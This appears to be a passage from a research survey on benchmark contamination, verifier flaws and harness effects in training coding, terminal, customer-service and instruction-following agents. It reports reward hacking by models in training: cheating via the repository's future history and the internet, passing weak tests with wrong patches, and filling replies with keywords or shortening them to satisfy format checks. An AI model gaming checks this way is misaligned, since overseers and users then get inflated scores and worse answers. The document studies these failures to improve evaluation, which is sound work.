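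Liu and colleagues say that the SWE-rebench task names cannot match the benchmark's either. This seems too strong, because some SWE-rebench tasks in their paper, such as `audreyr__cookiecutter-964`, follow the benchmark's naming pattern. Matching names may therefore have worked for one of the three collections. A more reliable check would first convert every name to a repository and a pull-request number.

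They compared repositories instead. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12, and only one of them, the web framework Flask, appeared in the training data. The curated set contained one Flask task, from pull request 3684, and the control set contained another, from pull request 3574. Neither is the benchmark's Flask problem. The set of 4,889 tasks had none from the 12 repositories.

Liu and colleagues argue that one task in 7,500 cannot plausibly affect the result, and the arithmetic supports this. Each problem on the 483-problem test counts for about 0.2 percentage points, so even if the Flask task had taught the model to solve the benchmark's Flask problem every time, it would explain almost none of the 17.6-point improvement.

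The screen covers SWE-bench Verified, which the team used to choose between versions of the model during training, but not SWE-bench Pro, the final test. It also covers only the tasks used for reinforcement learning. The underlying Qwen model may have seen all 12 repositories in its original training, and leading models can recall gold patches from SWE-bench Verified. Such knowledge would raise the score both before and after reinforcement learning, so it casts more doubt on the 65.0% score than on the improvement, though reinforcement learning could still make a model better at using what it remembers.

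### Text comparison for terminal tasks

Comparing repositories is less useful for terminal tasks, in which an agent works at a command line, because a language model often writes the whole task. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro generate tasks from combinations of subject, skill, difficulty and user persona. A second model checked and repaired them, leaving 13,565. The team found no sequence of 13 consecutive words that these task descriptions shared with Terminal-Bench or the smaller Terminal-Bench Lite.

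A description of *L* words contains *L* − 12 sequences of 13 words, and changing one word breaks up to 13 of them. Replacing every thirteenth word would therefore remove every match. A match is strong evidence of copying, because two writers rarely choose the same 13 words in a row by chance. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that nothing was copied, particularly when a language model writes all the training tasks. If Gemini had been trained on Terminal-Bench tasks, it could have reproduced their ideas without repeating their wording.

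In *WorkBorne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough screen. They built 7,882 terminal tasks around files collected from the web and then trained models to imitate 15,485 successful attempts at such tasks. They searched the training instructions and the complete attempts, including the agent's reasoning and tool output, for 13-word matches with the instructions of 350 benchmark tasks. These tasks came from Terminal-Bench Lite, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ClawEval, a test of general office-style work. Searching the complete attempts matters because a file from the web could contain benchmark text that the instruction never mentions. They also looked for the benchmarks' names and other signs of origin in the files and in the records of how each environment was built. None of these searches found an overlap.

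To find looser resemblances, Zhou and colleagues divided each instruction into five-word sequences and calculated the Jaccard similarity between training and benchmark instructions. The highest similarity was 0.0122, which would mean about five shared sequences between two instructions with 200 each. The team read 33 of the top-ranked pairs and found no shared goals, inputs or required outputs that would make the two instructions in a pair the same task.

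Reading the pairs was the only step in the four teams' screens that compared what the tasks required. But there are about 2.8 million possible pairs of training and benchmark tasks, and ranking them by wording is a poor way to find paraphrases, because two descriptions of the same job with no phrases in common would rank near the bottom. A language model could rank the pairs by how similar the required work is, which would give the human reviewers better candidates.

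### What a clean screen proves

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how many real overlaps the screen would catch. Let *p* be the probability, before the screen, that the training data contain a close relative of a test task. Let *s* be the chance that the screen flags it. If the screen never raises a false alarm, the probability that an overlap remains after a clean result is

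p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose *p* is 30%. A clean result lowers the probability to about 4% if the screen catches nine overlaps in ten, but only to 28% if it catches one in ten. Matching incompatible identifiers catches almost nothing, so a clean result from it barely changes the probability. Developers can estimate *s*, the share of overlaps a screen catches, by adding reworded, renamed and re-saved benchmark tasks to a copy of the training set and counting how many the screen flags.

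Even a perfect screen of this kind could rule out only shared content between the training environments and the benchmarks. The two could still share measurement errors, because these often come from verifiers, graders and harnesses, which none of the four screens compares.

Liu and colleagues show that verifiers can reward wrong solutions even in training tasks that have passed the usual check, in which the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. For 17,861 such tasks, a language model with access to the gold patch and tests wrote wrong solutions and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a plausible but wrong solution earned the full reward. For example, one issue reported that the image library Pillow crashed when inverting black-and-white images. The test called the function but did not check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

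The team then strengthened the tests and trained the same model twice on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the new ones. The issues, repositories and gold patches were identical, so none of the screens in the table would distinguish the two runs by their tasks. After 200 steps, the model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most of the paper's comparisons use a single run per condition, so the exact gap is uncertain. The experiment shows that changing only the verifier can move a benchmark score by several points. It is not evidence of inflation, because the looser tests lowered the score here.

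A weakness can also pass from a benchmark to a training set through the people or models that check quality. Badertdinov and colleagues labelled their tasks with a model trained on the human annotations of SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues point out that those annotations cover whether tests unfairly reject correct solutions, and that labels based on them don't address whether tests accept wrong ones. Quality checks could therefore miss tests that accept wrong solutions in two sets of tasks, even if the sets come from different repositories.

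Training and benchmark environments can also share flaws. The coding environments in Liu and colleagues' study originally included each project's full history, including the fix. When the team trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing that history, the share of attempts in which it looked at later versions rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% at step 200. In a separate test, a larger Qwen model attempted 60 SWE-bench Pro problems with access to the history and the internet. It cheated on 19 and solved 39, but solved only 30 when the team blocked access to both. Comparing tasks would not reveal such a flaw, even if training and benchmark environments both had it. Liu and colleagues removed the later history and cut off network access in both the training and benchmark environments.

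However, they used the same harness on both sides. Ivison and colleagues did the same in their main tests, and also measured the effect of changing the harness. All the scores below are from Terminal-Bench Lite.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
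| Terminus-2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that the training carries over to other harnesses, and it did in every harness they tried. The model also improved from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics, so it clearly learned more than the layout of one harness. But the gain in Terminus-2 was half the gain in the training harness. The difference between the two gains is about twice its standard error, and Terminus-2 is difficult for small models because they have to send individual keystrokes. Part of the improvement probably depends on the harness, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

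Zhou and colleagues spread their training attempts across 14 harnesses, which should reduce this dependence. One of them, Terminus-2, accounted for 7.8% of the attempts and was also the harness for their Terminal-Bench evaluation. Their 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.1% to 61.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They would need to train without the Terminus-2 attempts, or test in a harness not used in training, to find out whether the familiar harness helped.

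### When shared repositories are acceptable

Some overlap is legitimate if the claim is narrow enough. Suppose a company trains an agent on old issues from its own software and claims only that the agent can handle new issues in the same software. Testing it on unfamiliar repositories would not measure that ability, because knowing the company's code is part of the job. The test still needs issues whose fixes were absent from training. Issue and pull request dates, which SWE-rebench records, would help a developer choose them.

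Some overlap can also be acceptable when comparing two training methods. Liu and colleagues note that their curated and control sets each contain one Flask task, so the overlap cannot explain why curation worked better. This reasoning supports a claim about the difference between the two sets, provided the overlap helps both equally. That assumption is harmless with one task in each set, but it would need testing with several hundred, because a model might learn more about a project from well-specified tasks than from faulty ones.

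Readers usually take a score on SWE-bench Verified as a measure of how well a model repairs code in general, including code it has never seen, even when the evidence supports only a narrower claim. A developer who wants to support the broader claim should hold out whole repositories from training, although even this does not test the model on an unfamiliar domain, where scores can fall further. A developer who keeps shared repositories can list them and report separate scores for problems from shared and unshared repositories. For Liu and colleagues, removing the overlap would have been even simpler, because they needed to delete only one task from each set of 7,500.

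## Tool-using agents trained and tested in the same simulated world

Agents that handle bookings, returns and complaints are tested in a handful of invented companies, and developers often train them in the same ones. Every test task can then be new even though the agent has already trained with the company's records, rules, tools and customers. Coding agents are easier to test on unfamiliar software because developers can choose among thousands of public repositories.

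### An invented shop and its customers

τ-bench (2024) has two domains, an online shop and an airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a third, a telephone company.

The shop's database lists 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has six tools for reading these records and seven for changing them. Its prompt contains the shop's policy, which it must follow. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) reprints a version of this policy. The agent must identify each customer by email, or by name and postcode, even if the customer offers an account number. It may exchange a delivered shirt for one in another colour but not for a shoe. The exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent has to list every item to be exchanged before using it. It also needs an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes anything.

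A second language model plays the customer. It has private instructions about who the customer is and what they want, which the agent has to find out through conversation. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, the program also checks whether the agent told the customer a required fact.

Training in this shop can teach an agent general habits, such as asking for consent before it changes an order, but it can also teach the quirks of one exchange tool or of the model that plays the customer. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of the retail conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12%. The rates were lower, at 16% and 6%, in the telephone domain, where the customer operates a simulated phone whose settings limit what the customer can report. An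 agent that trains with the same customer model could learn to work around that model's usual mistakes, which would raise the agent's score without improving how it serves other customers.

The telephone domain also shows that different tasks may have much in common. Barres and colleagues built its tasks from small faults. Each fault has one function that causes it (such as turning on airplane mode), one that repairs it and one that checks the repair. They sorted the faults into 15 groups and combined faults from different groups into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. An agent trained on the other 2,171 would never have seen a test task, but it would have practised most of the faults in the test in other combinations.

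### Separating familiarity from difficulty

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained and tested small Qwen models in the retail domain of τ²-bench. Training and testing used the same shop, policy, tools and customer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 46.7% to 53.9%, while the 2-billion-parameter model fell from 41.2% to 40.2%. These scores don't show how much of its 7.2-point gain the larger model would keep at another company.

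Singh and colleagues provide a better test because they trained in some domains and tested in others. Their benchmark has 580 test tasks in ten domains. Each simulated customer has an emotional state, such as anxiety or exasperation. A dissatisfied customer can end the conversation, and the agent fails if it has not finished the task by then. The team generated training and test tasks from different sequences of tool calls, but in four domains (airline, retail, telecom and telehealth) both sets use the same database.

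The team generated training data by having a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters attempt 7,048 training tasks, of which it succeeded on 2,723. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate selected successful attempts. One version, Tracer-Low, learned from 1,498 attempts in the four domains above. Another, Tracer-High, learned from 1,958 attempts in all ten.

With the model GLM-5.2 playing the customer, the 8-billion-parameter Tracer-Low succeeded in 76.1% of attempts in its four training domains and 27.1% in the other six. Before this training, the same Qwen model scored 57.8% and 23.6%, so about 34 of the 49 percentage points between the two groups were there from the start. Training added 18.3 points in the training domains and 3.5 in the other six.

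| Model (8 billion parameters) | Model playing the customer | Four domains | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before this training | Qwen3-235B | 36.2% | 16.5% |
| Tracer-Low, trained in the four | Qwen3-235B | 49.6% | 20.7% |
| Tracer-High, trained in all ten | Qwen3-235B | 48.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3, before this training | GLM-5.2 | 57.8% | 23.6% |
| Tracer-Low, trained in the four | GLM-5.2 | 76.1% | 27.1% |

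Tracer-High shows that a small model can improve in the six domains unfamiliar to Tracer-Low. With the Qwen customer, Tracer-High trained in all ten domains and gained 14.8 points in those six. Tracer-Low trained only in the other four and gained 4.2 points in the same six, a little over a quarter as much. In the school domain, Tracer-Low scored 29.3% and Tracer-High 56.0%.

Singh and colleagues say that their models generalise effectively to unseen domains. Some ability did carry over, since the two smaller versions of Tracer-Low also gained about 5 and 7 points in the six domains. But the 8-billion-parameter model gained only about 4 points on 300 tasks, which by a rough calculation is only around twice the standard error. Most of the improvement depended on training in the domain.

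Tracer-High's gain probably did not depend on memorised records. The model gained 14.8 points in the six domains where training and test tasks have separate databases, and 12.0 points in the four where they share the same records. If knowledge of individual customers and orders had mattered most, the gain should have been larger in the four domains with shared records. The comparison suggests that the model learned the policies, the tools and the usual kinds of request, though it is not conclusive because the domains also differ in other ways.

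At 8 billion parameters, EnvScaler, a rival method that trains agents in automatically built environments, improved on the untrained model by 3.6 points in the same four domains and by 4.3 points in the other six. Singh and colleagues write that its gains are concentrated in the four domains, but as evidence they cite its scores at this size (39.8% and 20.8%) rather than its gains over the untrained model. Their claim does hold for the two smaller models.

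The difficulty of the domains also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much stronger model, scored 80.8% in the four domains and 75.2% in the six with the GLM customer, a gap of 5.6 points. The corresponding gap for the untrained Qwen3 model was 34 points. A developer therefore needs a baseline from the same model before training, because another model's scores can be misleading about which domains are hard.

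### Changing the customer

A company cannot choose which customers its agent will serve, so a gain that depends on one simulated customer is worth little. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, using GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% of those where leading commercial models played the customer. With base models that had not been adapted to the role, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with people.

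Phan and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to training that makes the commercial models helpful and explicit. Real customers leave preferences unstated, change their requirements or ignore a question. The error is large, but it would not distort a comparison of two agents if it affected both equally. In Singh and colleagues' tests, replacing the Qwen customer with GLM-5.2 raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score from 55.9% to 77.5%, but the same four models remained at the top.

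Training could upset this balance if an agent adapted to the customer it practised with. Singh and colleagues' data show no sign of this. Tracer-Low trained with the Qwen customer and not with GLM-5.2, yet its gain in its four training domains was 13.4 points with Qwen and 18.3 with GLM-5.2. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because tasks are easier for every model with GLM-5.2, but a strong dependence on the Qwen customer should have produced a larger gain with Qwen.

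Bao and colleagues changed the customer in a more controlled way. They let gpt-oss-120b write its reply, split the reply into sentences and replaced each sentence with the word "inaudible" at a fixed probability. The customer did not know what had been lost. The task, the reward and everything the customer knew stayed the same, so only the amount of information that reached the agent varied. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model in the shop:

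| Chance of losing a sentence | Before training | After training with the clear customer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 53.9% | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 40.5% | 51.0% | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 32.0% | 41.2% | 9.2 |

The agent trained only with the clear customer scored 12.7 points lower when 40% of sentences were missing. The untrained model lost even more, so the benefit of training did not shrink. Training with the unclear customer was no better preparation. An agent trained with 40% of sentences missing scored 39.2% under that condition, slightly less than the agent trained only with the clear customer.

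An exploratory comparison in the same paper used two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, as customers. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order reversed. Elsewhere in the study, three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so neither result is good evidence about whether agents do better with a familiar customer.

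Phan and colleagues used more customers than either study. They first trained a model, MIMESIS, to behave like a human user. They trained it on human conversations, then on 2,155 conversations whose participants had reported why they wrote each message, and finally with reinforcement learning on 13 awkward habits, such as adding requirements late or abandoning a thread. On τ-bench, success rates in conversations with MIMESIS were closer to those in conversations with humans than were the rates for any other simulator tested.

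The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent in five environments, with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user. They tested it in those five and in three held-out environments, with nine other models, none of them involved in the training, as the user. The agent's average score was 26.10 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.54 after training with MIMESIS, and the MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with each of the nine models. The average rose to 31.09 when the training also used notes from another model, which read the simulated user's private thoughts and described how the agent could have replied better.

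These results are good evidence that the choice of simulated user in training affects how well an agent handles unfamiliar users. They do not measure how much a familiar user inflates a score, because the main comparison never tests an agent with the user it trained with. The nearest case is the GPT-5.5-trained agent's test with GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5. If the agent had adapted to habits the two models share, its gap to the rival agent should have been smallest there. But it was 4.25 points behind, compared with 3.43 on average.

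The averages also combine familiar and held-out environments. Separate results with one of the nine users, a simulator called Ditto-8B, give some idea of the difference. Training with GPT-5.5 raised the agent's score in two held-out environments, from 30.4 to 45.6 in SearchGym and from 46.3 to 58.5 in TelepathyGym. In the third, IntentionGym, the score fell from 183.75 to 174.5 on a different scale. Among the environments used in training, the score rose from 3.0 to 14.6 on τ-bench tasks but fell from 50.4 to 42.5 on persuasion tasks.

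So an agent can improve in a new environment with a new user, and in two of these three cases it improved considerably. Tracer-Low's gains carried over much less to its six unfamiliar domains. This could be due to differences between the studies in training method, tasks or scoring. Phan and colleagues' agent also trained in five quite different environments, while Tracer-Low trained in four versions of customer service.

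### When training on the test adds nothing

Most benchmarks with a training set divide one pool of tasks at random, as Mehta and colleagues did with their computer-parts shop. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) introduced a measure for such benchmarks called the Oracle Performance Gap. A developer trains one copy of a model on the training split and another on the test split itself, then scores both on the test split:

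gap = score after training on the test split − score after training on the training split.

The second copy was trained on the exact test questions, so its score is a rough upper limit on what training can achieve. The paper found that the gap between the two copies' scores was often close to zero. It interprets this to mean that such benchmarks can no longer separate better training methods from worse ones, because an ordinary method already does about as well as training on the test questions.

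A small gap could also mean that the model learned the skill so thoroughly from the training tasks that seeing the test questions added little. Suppose a model scores 30% before training, 70% after training on the training split and 72% after training on the test split. The two-point gap is compatible with the model having learned a general skill, but also with it having learned only one shop's policy and tools, which the training tasks teach just as well as the test tasks do.

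Testing the model on different material can distinguish between the two explanations. If it also improves from 30% to about 70% in a company with a different policy and different tools, the skill is general, but if it reaches only 33%, the skill is specific to the original shop. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* ran tests of this kind and reports that models with strong benchmark scores had trouble when the type of problem, its difficulty or its premises changed. For the methods it examined, this supports the explanation that the skill is specific to the training material. Tracer-Low's results fit the same pattern, but Singh and colleagues did not train a model on their test tasks, so they cannot report a gap.

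The paper's criticism of the benchmarks can be right even where the learning is real, because once ordinary training reaches the upper limit, a better method cannot show its advantage on that test. The gap can also be small because neither copy learned much, so the report should also include the score before training. A large gap would be easier to interpret, since it would mean that practice on the exact questions still helps and that the training split does not reveal the answers.

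### Tuning the harness

A developer can also fit an agent to a benchmark without changing the model's weights. In the earlier notation J(θ, H), a developer who rewrites the prompt, renames the tools or changes how the harness shortens a long history is searching over H instead of θ. If they test each version on some of the benchmark's tasks and keep the best, those tasks have become training data.

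When a developer tries many versions of a harness and keeps the one with the best score, luck alone can make the search look successful. The airline domain of τ²-bench, for example, has 50 tasks. If ten versions each have an independent 50% chance of passing each task, a single score has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of the ten scores will average around 61%. Retesting that version on fresh airline tasks would remove the advantage due to luck, but not a real improvement that suits only this airline, such as a line in the prompt about its baggage rules. To detect that, the developer has to freeze the harness and test it in another domain.

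A model can also adapt to a harness through training, as Ivison and colleagues' terminal agents probably did. Singh and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when they compared Tracer with other trained agents. Two rival methods had used a prompt that wraps the policy in τ²-bench's own instructions, while Tracer's prompt contains only the policy. The team tested every model with the format it had trained on, which is a fair way to measure what each agent can do under good conditions. A company that wants to use one of these models in its own software would learn more from a test in which all the formats are new to the models.

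The largest recent harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules the agent has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's context (the text it can see at any one time).

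The 37-point gap shows that the result depends heavily on the harness. It is not evidence of contamination, because both runs used the same model, with the same memorised material in its weights. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score measures OpenAI's model and software together, so it is not comparable with a rival's score in the Standard harness.

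The two scores don't show how widely useful the adapter's features are. The foundation keeps the scored environments semi-private, which makes it harder to tune on them directly, but a developer can still tune a harness on public environments of the same kind. A more informative test would compare both harnesses on long tasks unlike these games. If the adapter helped there too, it would be a general improvement in how the model handles long histories.

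### Matching the test to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, proposes that the broader the ability a developer claims for an agent, the more the held-out test material has to differ from the material used to build it. An airline that trains an agent for its own service desk needs to test it only on new requests. A developer who claims that the same agent can handle customer service in general has to test it on companies that were not used in its training.

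For agents of this kind, the rule might work out as follows:

| Claim about the agent | What must be new in the test | Closest evidence above |
|---|---|---|
| It handles new requests at this company | The tasks | Tracer-Low in its four training domains |
| It will still work when the company's records change | The tasks and the database | Tracer-High in the six domains with separate databases |
| It copes with customers unlike those in training | The tasks and the simulated customer | Tracer-Low with GLM-5.2 as the customer |
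| It can work for other companies | The tasks, database, policy and tools | Tracer-Low in the six other domains |
| It can work in other software | The harness, along with whatever else the claim covers | Ivison and colleagues' tests in three other harnesses |

A claim of general ability combines all five rows, so a test of it should change all these parts. If they all change together, however, a low score would not show which part caused it. Singh and colleagues' results are informative because they cover the same model before and after training, with two customers and in both groups of domains. In all their tests, though, success depends on the final state of a database, as it did in training, and a developer can hold out the checking program too.

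## IFEval and IFBench: training on the test's own checking programs

The effect of using the same checking programs in training and testing is easiest to see outside agent work, in tests of whether a language model follows exact instructions about the form of its reply. In most of these tests, the model writes a single answer and uses no tools. The checking programs are few and public, so a researcher can list every program used to score a test and compare the list with the programs that set the reward in training.

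### How a check becomes a reward

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. Each prompt combines an ordinary request, such as a question about the first artificial ice rink, with one or more constraints on the answer. There are 25 types of constraint, including word limits, required keywords and replies entirely in lower case, and a short program checks each type. In the strictest version of the score, a reply passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt.

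One of the 25 types tells the model to avoid commas. A program for this only has to search the reply:

v(reply) = 1 if the reply contains no comma, and 0 otherwise.

IFEval uses checking programs to score replies to its test prompts. A developer can add a constraint from one of these prompts to thousands of other requests and use its checking program, unchanged, as the training reward.

Such programs can be wrong. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text match fails the reply because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a looser score, which ignores such marks and can skip the first or last line of a reply. But a model trained with the strict program as its reward is rewarded for leaving the postscript plain. Its strict score would rise even if readers saw no improvement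 in how it followed instructions. In the earlier notation, this is an increase in e and not in A.

Public datasets make this kind of training easy. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses 56,339 prompts from the Llama-Nemotron collection, all with constraints from IFEval's 25 types. It deliberately matches training to evaluation so that a difference in verifiers doesn't affect its comparison of ways to compute rewards. The design is sensible for that comparison, but the resulting IFEval scores provide little evidence about other kinds of constraint.

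### New constraints with new programs

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types. To test this, the team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 other constraint types, each with its own checking program. One type requires two statements for every question, and another requires words that alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. Most of the requests come from previously unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots. The team also wrote 29 separate constraint types for training, called IFTrain.

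A developer can keep every IFEval prompt out of training and still train on all the programs IFEval uses for scoring. With IFBench, both the programs and the prompts stay out of training if developers train only on IFTrain and IFEval constraints.

IFTrain and IFBench share one constraint, which asks for a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Other constraints are similar. IFTrain asks for one palindrome and IFBench for ten, and both ask the model to copy part of the prompt, one counting characters and the other counting words. If the 58 types occur about equally often, each affects only about five of the 300 prompts, so the shared constraint alone can't explain a large gain, though the similar ones could contribute more.

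When IFBench appeared, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues take such gaps as a sign of overfitting, but they deliberately chose difficult constraints, so a model trained on neither set would probably also score lower on IFBench.

Changes during training are more informative. The team trained several models by reinforcement learning, with a recipe that combines the constraints of IFTrain and IFEval. For three models that had already learned to follow instructions, the scores were:

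| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (before its final training stage) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

All three models gained at least as many points on IFBench, where nearly all the checking programs were new to them, as on IFEval, whose programs they had trained with. This is strong evidence that some of the training carries over. But IFEval left less room for improvement. Training removed 59% of Tülu's failures on IFEval and 26% of its failures on IFBench. For Qwen the figures were 57% and 21%, but for OLMo both were about a third. So whether familiar programs gave an advantage depends on the model and on how one measures the gain.

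### Varying the training constraints

A better test changes only the training constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues started with the 29 IFTrain constraint types and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they added. If the extra types had helped only by making training more varied, both scores should have risen. Part of the improvement on IFEval therefore seems to come from practice with its own constraints.

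Even the numbers in a constraint can affect scores. In another experiment, the model trained on different ranges from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. It scored consistently lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's ranges. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

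The team also removed categories of constraint from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format hardly changed it. Tülu already met 94% of the format constraints before this training, so it had little left to learn about format, though models may also learn about it from other constraints.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, built training examples from 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested on the other 108. The two sets shared types of constraint but not necessarily the exact checking code, because a language model wrote the checking programs for the training data. With their best training method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on the 108 prompts, but only from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench. Testing only on held-out IFEval prompts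 would have shown the 19.5-point gain but not how little of it carried over to IFBench.

The same method gave a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which improved from 80.6% to 88.0% on IFEval and from 22.5% to 36.4% on IFBench. It had less room to improve on IFEval, but a gain of nearly 14 points on IFBench is hard to explain if models learn only the constraints they practise.

### Training on broader constraints

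Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about unseen constraints in *VERIF*. They trained an early version of Tülu 3 on about 22,000 instructions with five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Programs written by a language model checked the first three, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged content and style. The trained model's IFEval score rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. It improved on most of the benchmark's nine groups of constraints, including some with no counterpart in training. The exceptions were instructions about how to start or end a reply, and about which language to use, where the model already scored 100%.

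"Unseen" covers less than it may seem to, because 14 of IFEval's 25 types concern length, keywords or format. Peng and colleagues also found larger gains for the types covered in training. Their most useful evidence comes from repeating the training with parts of the reward removed:

| What earned a reward | IFEval score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All five types, checked by programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 16.1 |
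| All five types, judged by QwQ-32B alone | 81.7 | 13.3 |
| Content and style only, judged by QwQ-32B | 76.2 | 7.8 |
| Length, keywords and format only, checked by programs | 74.7 | 6.3 |

Replacing the checking programs with a language model lowered the score by only 2.8 points, so most of the gain did not require rewards from code. Rewarding only content and style, which IFEval barely tests, still produced about half of the full gain. This is close to an experiment with held-out verifier types, and it suggests that much of instruction following is a general skill.

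Some of that half may have nothing to do with instructions. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on mathematics alone, with a reward for correct final answers. The models' average success rates rose by 6.5 and 7.9 points on IFEval, and by 3.2 and 1.6 points on IFBench. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models had less prior training than Tülu, so these gains can't simply be subtracted from those of Peng and colleagues. But they show that scores on both tests can rise without any reward for following instructions.

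The two main papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models don't generalise well to unseen constraints, based on scores that remain low on 58 difficult types, while Peng and colleagues conclude that training does generalise, based on higher scores on IFEval's easier types. In both papers, models improve somewhat on constraints they haven't practised. It is still unclear how quickly this benefit shrinks as constraints become less familiar. Testing Peng and colleagues' models on the 58 types would help to answer this, but they did not do so. The "IFBench" in their paper is an unrelated benchmark with the same name.

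### Neither test checks the answer

IFEval and IFBench both check whether a reply meets its constraints, and largely ignore whether it answers the request. Pyatkin and colleagues show what can happen when a model is trained on the same kind of check. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with instructions to use at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never discussed flowers or prices.

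When GPT-4.1 judged how well replies answered the requests without their constraints, it preferred those from before the training. A second run used a reward that also depended on a general quality score from another model. With this reward, Tülu scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 21.3 after the original training. But its IFBench score was only about 30%, compared with 44.6%. The two runs differed in other settings too, but the drop suggests that the original training achieved some of its gain by making the answers worse.

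*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The team, at AI21 Labs, trained Qwen2.5-7B either on IFTrain or on its own dataset, LIFT-Train, in which the model writes structured documents and is rewarded mostly for their content. A language model judges the content, and the team uses the same scoring method for training and for its benchmark, LIFT-Bench.

| Benchmark | What it checks | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
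|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Form | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| IFEval | Form | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| LIFT-Bench | Form and content | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | Expert-written criteria | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | Form and content | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points, even though almost all of the constraint types were new, but it did not improve scores on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench. The median reply to a set of validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 during the same training, and later to 18. A very short reply can easily avoid commas or repeated words, and neither IFEval nor IFBench deducts points for leaving out most of the answer.

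IFBench's constraint types are therefore held out, but they do not really differ in kind from the old ones, because the 58 new programs mostly have the same weakness. If training teaches a model to neglect the answer, its score can rise even on constraints it has never seen. An evaluator who wants a measurement independent of training has to change what the verifier examines, not only the list of constraints.

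LIFT-Train has a similar problem. It raised the score on its own benchmark by 39.9 points, but no other score by more than 1.1. The training tasks come from the same generator as the test tasks, and the reward is the benchmark's own scoring function. Most of the 39.9 points appear to depend on this overlap. The content reward did prevent the collapse in reply length, which is an advantage over IFTrain.

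### Once the new checkers are public

Pyatkin and colleagues published the code for IFBench, including the programs that check the 58 test constraints. Anyone can now attach those constraints to new requests and use the programs as rewards. A screen that compares prompts would find no overlap. For a model trained this way, IFBench would have the same limitation as IFEval, with 58 familiar constraint types instead of 25.

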